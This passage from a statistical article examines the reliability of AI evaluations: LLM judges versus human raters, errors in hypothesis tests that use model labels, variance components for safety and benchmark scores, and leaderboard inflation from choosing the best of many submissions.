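Messing also compared model judges with the nine people who rated answers about state institutions. Three models judged the same 50 answers with five wordings of the instructions and three temperatures, for a total of 45 combinations. Individual combinations agreed with the human majority on 66% to 84% of the answers, with an average of 76.3%. Combining the verdicts across judges and temperatures raised agreement to 80%. The combinations were less accurate on the answers they disagreed about more, with a correlation of −0.68 between disagreement and accuracy. A tester who can collect only a few human ratings should therefore collect them for the answers that divide the model judges. But those ratings would not give a fair estimate of the judges' overall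 accuracy, because they would come from the hardest cases.

### Wrong conclusions from accurate labels

Many social scientists now use models to label texts, for example by topic or political position, and then test hypotheses on the labels. Even very accurate labels can lead to a wrong conclusion if errors are more common in some groups than in others. Suppose a researcher compares two groups of 5,000 tweets, and 30% of the tweets in each group are really critical of a policy. The model finds every critical tweet, but also wrongly labels 5% of the others as critical in the first group and 8% in the second. The measured shares are then 33.5% and 35.6%. The labels are more than 94% accurate in both groups, yet a standard test finds a significant difference where none exists, and adding more tweets would make this false result look more certain.

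Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels from a language model lead to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts, with at least five prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the reference labels, mostly from people, and again with each set of model labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if the model labels showed an effect that the reference labels did not, missed an effect that the reference labels showed, or reversed its direction.

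| Source of labels | False effects | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. By this measure, the smallest Llama model was hardly better than random labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real effect, the estimated effect size was within 10% of the reference in only 2.7% of cases.

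These figures could overstate or understate the risk. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as changed whenever a result crossed the usual threshold for significance, and errors were most common near that threshold. A second team of human labellers might have reversed some of those borderline results too. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. On the other hand, the researchers had removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, so the models had an easier job than they would in practice. The risk also didn't correlate with how well people agreed on a task, so a task that is clear to people isn't necessarily safe to give to a model.

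A dishonest researcher could mislead readers far more by choosing which results to report. Where the reference labels showed no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one for 94.4% of the hypotheses. Where there was an effect, at least one combination missed it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, a researcher could find a false effect for 69.7% of the hypotheses where the reference labels showed none. Baumann and colleagues recommend publicly committing to the models and prompts in advance and reporting every result.

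Human labels helped most against false effects. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false effects was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. But a sample that small misses many real effects, and even with 1,000 human labels the overall risk of error was about 20%. Statistical corrections for the model's errors also reduced false effects, but they could raise the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

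### When may a model replace human raters?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. A researcher recruits at least three people to rate 50 to 100 items and has the model rate the same items. The test then sets one person aside and asks whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people on each item. Ties count for both. The model wins against that person if

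```
share of items where the model does at least as well
    > share of items where the person does at least as well − ε
```

and the difference is statistically significant. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The test repeats this for every person, corrects for the number of comparisons, and approves the model if it wins against at least half of them.

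Suppose the model does better than one expert on 15 of 100 items, the expert does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the shares are 80% for the model and 85% for the expert. With an allowance of 0.2, the model clearly wins, although it was slightly worse than the expert. With an allowance of 0.1, the difference is no longer significant, so the model does not win. A pass therefore means the model is good enough for its price, and the researcher has to decide how much loss of quality is acceptable.

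Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some way of prompting, but success depended on the details of the task. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. Passing on one question therefore doesn't reliably predict passing on another, even for the same images.

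The original test requires the same people to rate every item, which was not the case in 11 of the 20 datasets collected by Omar and colleagues. Their version draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks how far alpha falls. The drop can be at most a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha). For example, if people have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panel's alpha must stay above 0.56, with enough data to rule out chance.

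They used this version to test 18 newer models, and 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. When they took the best of up to five ways of prompting for each combination, 95 passed, though with several attempts some may have passed by luck. All 11 text models passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a task about loneliness, on which people agreed very closely (alpha of 0.90).

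One dataset of images came with correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether their test approved the right models. The test passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompting that were at least as accurate as a typical person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. That is encouraging, but most open-ended tasks have no correct labels. On those tasks, both tests measure agreement with people and cannot detect a mistake that people and models share.

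Neither test suits questions that divide people unless it is changed. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for questions with a fixed set of labels, a model that always gives the majority's answer gets the best possible result on their measure of how models compare with human raters. Such a model would be ideal for sorting restaurant reviews, but it would leave out every minority view on whether a joke is offensive. When people disagree a great deal, models usually fail the original test, while a model that guesses at random can pass the newer one if alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using their test only when alpha among people is at least 0.2.

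Even a clear pass does not rule out the problem with the tweets. Both tests measure agreement over all the items, so a model can pass while making more errors in one group than in the other. A researcher who wants to compare groups needs to have human labels from each group and repeat the check after changing the model or the prompt.

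## Which source of uncertainty is largest, and how can it be measured?

Most experiments on predictability vary one thing and hold the rest fixed, which makes their results hard to compare. Sclar and colleagues found a median gap of 7.5 points between the best and worst of ten prompt formats, while Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a standard deviation of 4.4 points between training seeds. We can't conclude from these figures that format matters more than the seed, because they measure spread differently. The best and worst of ten random draws are usually about three standard deviations apart, so the 7.5-point gap corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 2.4. The two teams also used different models and tasks.

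Comparing the sources fairly requires an experiment that varies several of them together and measures their effects in the same unit. The few experiments of this kind have found no single largest source. Which source is largest depends on whether the goal is to predict one verdict, an average score or the gap between two models.

### Varying several things at once

The usual measure of uncertainty is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation. Variance is convenient because the contributions of independent sources add up to the total. The part from one source is called its variance component.

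A tester can separate the components by having every judge score every item under every wording of the instructions. Suppose two judges each score the same two answers out of 10. Judge A gives 8 and 6, and judge B gives 7 and 5. Judge B is a point stricter on both answers, which is a main effect of the judge. Now suppose A gives 8 and 6 but B gives 6 and 8. Both judges average 7 and both answers average 7, so there is no main effect of judge or answer. Each score is still a point away from 7 because the judges disagree about which answer is better. Statisticians call this an interaction between item and judge, and a tester can find it only if both judges score both answers.

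Each judge also has to score the same answer several times, because with a single score a lasting disagreement looks the same as a random slip. The judge has to score the answer afresh each time. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, describes an experiment in which the service that passed requests to the judges at first returned a stored copy of the earlier reply for 99.8% of the repeats. If this had been missed, the judges would have appeared perfectly consistent.

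The method comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 and which researchers mostly used to study how reliably raters mark students' work. It has two stages. A generalizability study estimates the variance components from a crossed experiment like the one above. A decision study then puts them into a formula to predict how precise other designs would be. A simplified version for the average score on a test is

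```
variance of the average = items/N + prompts/V + judges/M
                        + (item × judge)/(N·M)
                        + residual/(N·V·M·R)
```

Each word stands for a variance component. N is the number of items, V the number of wordings, M the number of judges and R the number of repeats. The residual is the remaining variance, including random variation between repeats. A full version has further interactions, such as one between wording and judge.

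The formula shows that a component shrinks only if the tester adds more of the thing it comes from, so adding items doesn't reduce the judges' term. In an invented example, items have a standard deviation of 0.4, judges have one of 0.03, and everything else is zero. With 1,000 items and one judge, the variance of the average is 0.4²/1,000 + 0.03², or 0.00106, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.033.

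| Items | Judges | Verdicts needed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 0.021 |

Using ten times as many items barely reduces the standard error, because error from the judge keeps it at 0.03 or above. Adding two more judges reduces it considerably and costs less than a third as much.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval counts only the variation between items. In the first row, it would extend 2.5 percentage points either way, but it should extend 6.4 to reflect the true uncertainty. As a result, it would contain the average that a large pool of judges would give only about 55% of the time. With 10,000 items, the interval would be much narrower but the result would not be much more accurate, so the interval would contain that average only about 20% of the time.

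### The judge's share of a safety score

Messing ran a crossed experiment on AILuminate, a safety test from the consortium MLCommons. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, each answered 36 prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, producing 141 usable answers. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labelled every answer safe or unsafe, eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. About 94% of the 50,760 verdicts were "safe".

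The next table gives the shares of variance for a single verdict and for the overall safe rate. The single-verdict shares leave out the judges' general strictness, which is how often each judge gives a "safe" verdict overall.

| Source | Share for a single verdict | Number it averages over | Share for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item × judge | 44.2% | 423 | 16.7% |
| Residual | 28.5% | 6,345 or more | under 0.5% |
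| Items within a hazard category | 17.9% | 141 | 20.8% |
| Item × wording | 4.0% | 705 | under 5% |
| Wording × judge | about 1% | 15 | 12.4% |
| Judges' general strictness | – | 3 | 43.8% |

For a single verdict, the largest source of uncertainty is disagreement about which particular answers are safe. In the overall rate, that disagreement largely averages out over 141 answers, while differences in strictness average out over only three judges. The formula implies that strictness would be a little under 1% of the variance of a single verdict, or a standard deviation of roughly 2 percentage points between the judges' overall rates. Even so, it accounts for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the overall rate.

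The main effects of wording and temperature were negligible. This is consistent with the evidence that wording matters, because Messing varied the judges' instructions, not the prompts that the four models answered. Each model answered each prompt once, so the experiment can't show how much a reworded request or a new sample would have changed the answers.

A decision study of 360 possible designs showed where spending more would reduce the standard error. The cheapest common practice is to use one judge and one wording for all 141 answers. A design with fewer items and more judges had a standard error 9% lower for the same cost. Keeping all the items and using three judges and three wordings lowered the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full experiment, with eight repeats, lowered it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

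Researchers can learn most of this beforehand from a small trial. In a separate experiment on political leaning, Messing tested whether 30 of the 150 items and three of the five wordings would have led to the same design as the full dataset. The ranking of the components from this subset was correct. The predicted variance for the full design was within 5.8% of the true figure when judges compared pairs of answers, but 25.5% too low when they gave ratings. The trial data were part of the full dataset, so an independent trial would probably do somewhat worse.

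### How firm is that result?

The ranking of sources depends on the statistical model. A supplementary calculation by Messing uses a formula with no term for the judges' general strictness. Under that formula, the standard error for the safe rate is 0.014 and adding items would help most, because doubling them would cut the variance by 38.7%. If the formula included strictness, the same data would give a standard error of about 0.019. Doubling the items would then cut the variance by only about a fifth, and the tester would do better to add judges.

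The shares also depend on the scale. Those above treat a verdict as a number, 0 or 1. A logistic model uses log-odds, in which going from 94% to 99% counts about nine times as much as going from 50% to 55%. With such a model, the item-by-judge interaction rises from 44.2% to 87.0% of the variance of a single verdict. Neither figure is wrong, but the first is probably the one to use for the uncertainty of a rate in percentage points.

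The difference is so sharp partly because unsafe answers were rare. If 94% of verdicts are "safe", the unsafe verdicts are equivalent to only eight or nine of the 141 answers, so the estimates depend heavily on a few disputed cases. The random variation in verdicts was also more than 30 times as large for answers about sex crimes as for specialised advice, so a different mix of hazards would have given different shares. Rare failures also make yes-or-no labels less informative. In Messing's simulations, the rank correlation between such labels and the true order of the items fell from 0.60 when half the items were positive to 0.06 when only one in 2,000 was. Comparing items in pairs still gave a correlation of about 0.73.

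Stronger judges still disagreed about particular answers. On a smaller set of 24 items, this interaction accounted for 23.8% of the variance with the original three judges, 28.3% with three open models and 60.6% with the strongest judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The exact percentages are uncertain with so few items, but they suggest that weak judges are not the only cause of disagreement.

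Three judges are also a very small sample. If they were drawn at random from a normally distributed population of judges, the 95% confidence interval for the population's standard deviation would run from about half the measured value to about six times it. Messing avoids this problem by treating the three as deliberately chosen, so the 43.8% describes only these judges and can't be assumed to hold for others.

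The share of variance that comes from each source depends on the quality being measured, even with the same set of judges. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same material for several qualities. Real differences in the material accounted for 34.4% of the variance on average, but 74% for sentiment. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that 55.3% of the variance in repeated ratings lay between questions and 44.7% was noise within a question. A single list of the largest sources of uncertainty would therefore mislead most testers, who need estimates for their own task.

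### When there is an answer key

A program can mark multiple-choice answers, so no judge is needed. Messing gave 200 MMLU questions to three models under five wordings and three temperatures, eight times each, for 72,000 answers. Differences between questions accounted for 43.4% of the variance of a single answer. The interaction between question and model accounted for another 20.6%, because the models' knowledge differed, and 19.8% was residual. The main effect of wording accounted for 0.5%.

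The 0.5% from wording can still matter in an average, because adding questions doesn't reduce it. With 200 questions and one wording, the 43.4% from questions shrinks to about 0.2%, while the 0.5% stays the same. It was therefore best to spend the budget on more questions first, then on more wordings once all 200 questions were in use. At large budgets, this halved the typical error compared with asking each question three times in the same words, so the repeated calls were mostly wasted.

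Messing also checked how often ordinary 95% intervals contained the average over all configurations in an experiment. Each interval came from one wording, one temperature and one judge (or, for MMLU, one tested model).

| Test | Ordinary standard error too small by | Ordinary interval contains the average | Corrected interval contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 93% | 93% |
| Safety verdicts | 43% | 80% | 93% |
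| Political leaning, rated 1 to 5 | 41% | 49% | 93% |

The MMLU intervals did well despite being far too narrow, because wording hardly affected two of the three models. On the political ratings, a tester who trusted the usual interval would have been wrong about half the time. Larger samples made the usual interval less reliable, as in the invented example. When model judges scored matches from Chatbot Arena, it worked properly with 100 matches but contained the average only 79% of the time with 2,000.

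Correcting the interval doesn't help if the average itself is meaningless. In another version of the political experiment, judges compared two responses, A and B. Depending on the wording and temperature, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked A in 5% to 15% of cases, GPT-4o in 22% to 34% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55% to 71%. The average of 34% combined three incompatible answers, so Messing left this version out of the comparison. Researchers should find out why the judges differ so much, since a wider interval would only hide the problem.

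Messing also compared the combined verdicts with human judgments. On 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, combining three judges and five wordings raised agreement with the human vote from 67.0% to 74.9% when the judges rated each response separately, and from 68.3% to 71.9% when they compared the two responses directly. On the 50 answers about state institutions, the combined verdict was closer to the human majority than about 73% of single configurations drawn at random. The other 27% were more accurate than the combined verdict, but a tester can't identify them in advance.

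### Telling two models apart

Someone choosing between two models needs only the gap between their scores. A judge's strictness changes that gap only if the judge is stricter with one model than with the other, which is an interaction between model and judge.

Anand measured this with about 350,000 judgements. The experiment covered 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt configuration, and nine judges who scored single answers from 0 to 5. In the notation used above, the reliability of the comparison is

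```
reliability = systems / (systems + error)

error = (system × item)/N + (system × judge)/M
      + (system × item × judge)/(N·M) + residual/(N·M·R)
```

Reliability is 1 if all the differences in average score reflect real differences between systems, and 0 if none do. Testers often want at least 0.8. With a single judge and unlimited items, every error term disappears except (system × judge), so reliability can't exceed systems / (systems + system × judge). The table shows this maximum for three well-known tests of open-ended answers.

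| Test | Highest possible reliability with one judge | Judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 items |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 |

These figures are pessimistic because Anand included a weak judge and an outdated one to see how much they would disagree with the rest. With only the six current judges, the ceiling for MT-Bench rises to 0.798, just short of the target, and five judges are enough. The other tests pass 0.8 with one judge. The algebra implies a ceiling, but its height depends on which judges a tester would consider using, which published results almost never state.

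The smallest difference that a test can reliably detect is 1.96 × √(2 × error). With 30 items, one judge and one run, it was between 0.58 and 1.24 points on a scale of 0 to 5, depending on the test. The median of 60 improvements that Anand collected from published papers was 0.28 points. One run with one judge and 30 items therefore can't reliably detect a typical published improvement on such a test, even if it is real. The systems in the experiment ranged from 2024 models to the newest, which made them easier to tell apart. Among ten current frontier models, differences between the models accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of the four sets of items.

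Changing the method of judging helped more than adding judges. Using MT-Bench's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers reduced the number of judges needed on the same prompts from 18 to 3. When judges instead compared two answers directly, in both orders, the ceiling rose to 0.986, so a single judge was enough. A system still won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

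This seems to conflict with the political experiment, where direct comparison made the judges disagree more. The results probably differ because the experiments were estimating different things. Messing measured the share of cases in which A wins, and a judge who favours whichever response comes second distorts that share. In a ranking of systems, showing every pair in both orders largely cancels the effect of this preference.

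### The best of 27 tries

A score can also be misleading because of the way a developer chose it. If a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the highest score, luck will tend to favour the winner. For K versions that are really equally good, the expected inflation is

```
inflation = (expected highest of K standard normal draws) × σ
```

where σ is the standard deviation of a measured score. The first factor is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27.

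Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* by submitting identical copies of one model to Chatbot Arena. The copies got different scores, so a developer who could withdraw the lower-scoring copy would have gained a better score without improving the model. Submitting different versions could raise the score further. According to Messing, the study also documented that Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on the site before launch and published only the top scorer.

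Messing then resampled the 4,676 matches to estimate how much a developer could gain from 27 tries. The site's scores use the Elo scale from chess, on which a model with a 56-point lead wins about 58% of comparisons.

| Who decides the matches | Expected gain from the best of 27 |
|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 points |
| One model judge, one wording | 56 |
| One model judge, five wordings | 46 |
| Three model judges, one wording | 46 |
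| Three model judges, five wordings | 32 |

Averaging over judges and wordings reduces σ, and the gain falls in proportion. The figures for model judges assume that the developer can exploit both the judge's configuration and chance variation in the matches. If every version on a site faced the same fixed judge, part of that advantage would cancel.

These gains also don't measure how much Llama 4's score was inflated, because the 27 versions presumably differed in quality, and picking the best of them is partly a legitimate way to find a good model. But a buyer should expect the chosen version to score lower when retested. The developer could remove this bias by choosing a version on one set of matches and reporting its score on a new set.

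### What no one has varied together

These experiments used finished models, so Messing and Anand can estimate how far a score would move with new items or a new judge, but not how far it would move if the developer trained the model again. Studies of repeated training have the opposite limitation. Chang and colleagues separated the effects of data recipe, pretraining run and post-training seed on jailbreaks, but they relied on one judge model for nearly all their verdicts. An experiment's measured variance leaves out the effect of anything the experiment holds fixed, even if that effect is large.

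These results do not settle whether retraining or the judge matters more, because the models, prompts and failure rates were all different. In the jailbreak experiment, a single model's failure rate typically differed from its recipe's long-run average by 3.4 points, compared with about 2 points between judges on AILuminate. That comparison suggests that retraining matters more, but auditing the jailbreak judge lowered the estimated failure rate by 25 points, suggesting that the judge matters far more.

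A better experiment would cross training with measurement. Suppose a team took four data recipes, pretrained five models on each with different seeds, and post-trained every model twice. It would have 40 finished models from 20 pretraining runs. Each model would answer 200 requests in three wordings, five times each, and three judges would score every answer under two versions of their instructions. That makes 120,000 answers and 720,000 verdicts. For the average failure rate of one recipe, the most important terms would be

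```
variance of the average = runs/P + post-training/(P·Q)
                        + items/N + (run × item)/(P·N)
                        + judges/M + (run × judge)/(P·M) + ...
```

where P is the number of pretraining runs and Q the number of post-trained versions of each. The last term shown is the one that existing studies can't estimate. It would be large if some judges were more lenient towards certain retrained models, perhaps because those models phrased their refusals differently. A forecast for the next model from the recipe would also have to include the whole runs component and the whole post-training component, in addition to the uncertainty in the average.

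Most teams could afford the verdicts, about twice as many as Anand collected, but not the training. Chang and colleagues needed 745 processor-hours to rerun one model with a billion weights, so 20 pretraining runs of that size would take about 15,000 hours. At 7 billion weights, using the earlier figure of 15,000 hours per model, 20 runs would take 300,000 hours. Using fewer runs would save money but make the estimate of the standard deviation between runs less precise. Even with all 20 runs, five on each of four recipes, the 95% range for that standard deviation would extend from about 25% below the measured value to 50% above it.

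A smaller study could avoid new training by reusing the 150 models from the jailbreak experiment and having two more judges score a random sample of their answers. Not every judge would need to score every answer, because Messing's method can handle missing scores with some loss of precision. This would give a first estimate of the interaction between training run and judge, but little information about commercial models. A developer with only one full-scale pretraining run cannot directly estimate the variance between runs, no matter how many judges score the model's answers.
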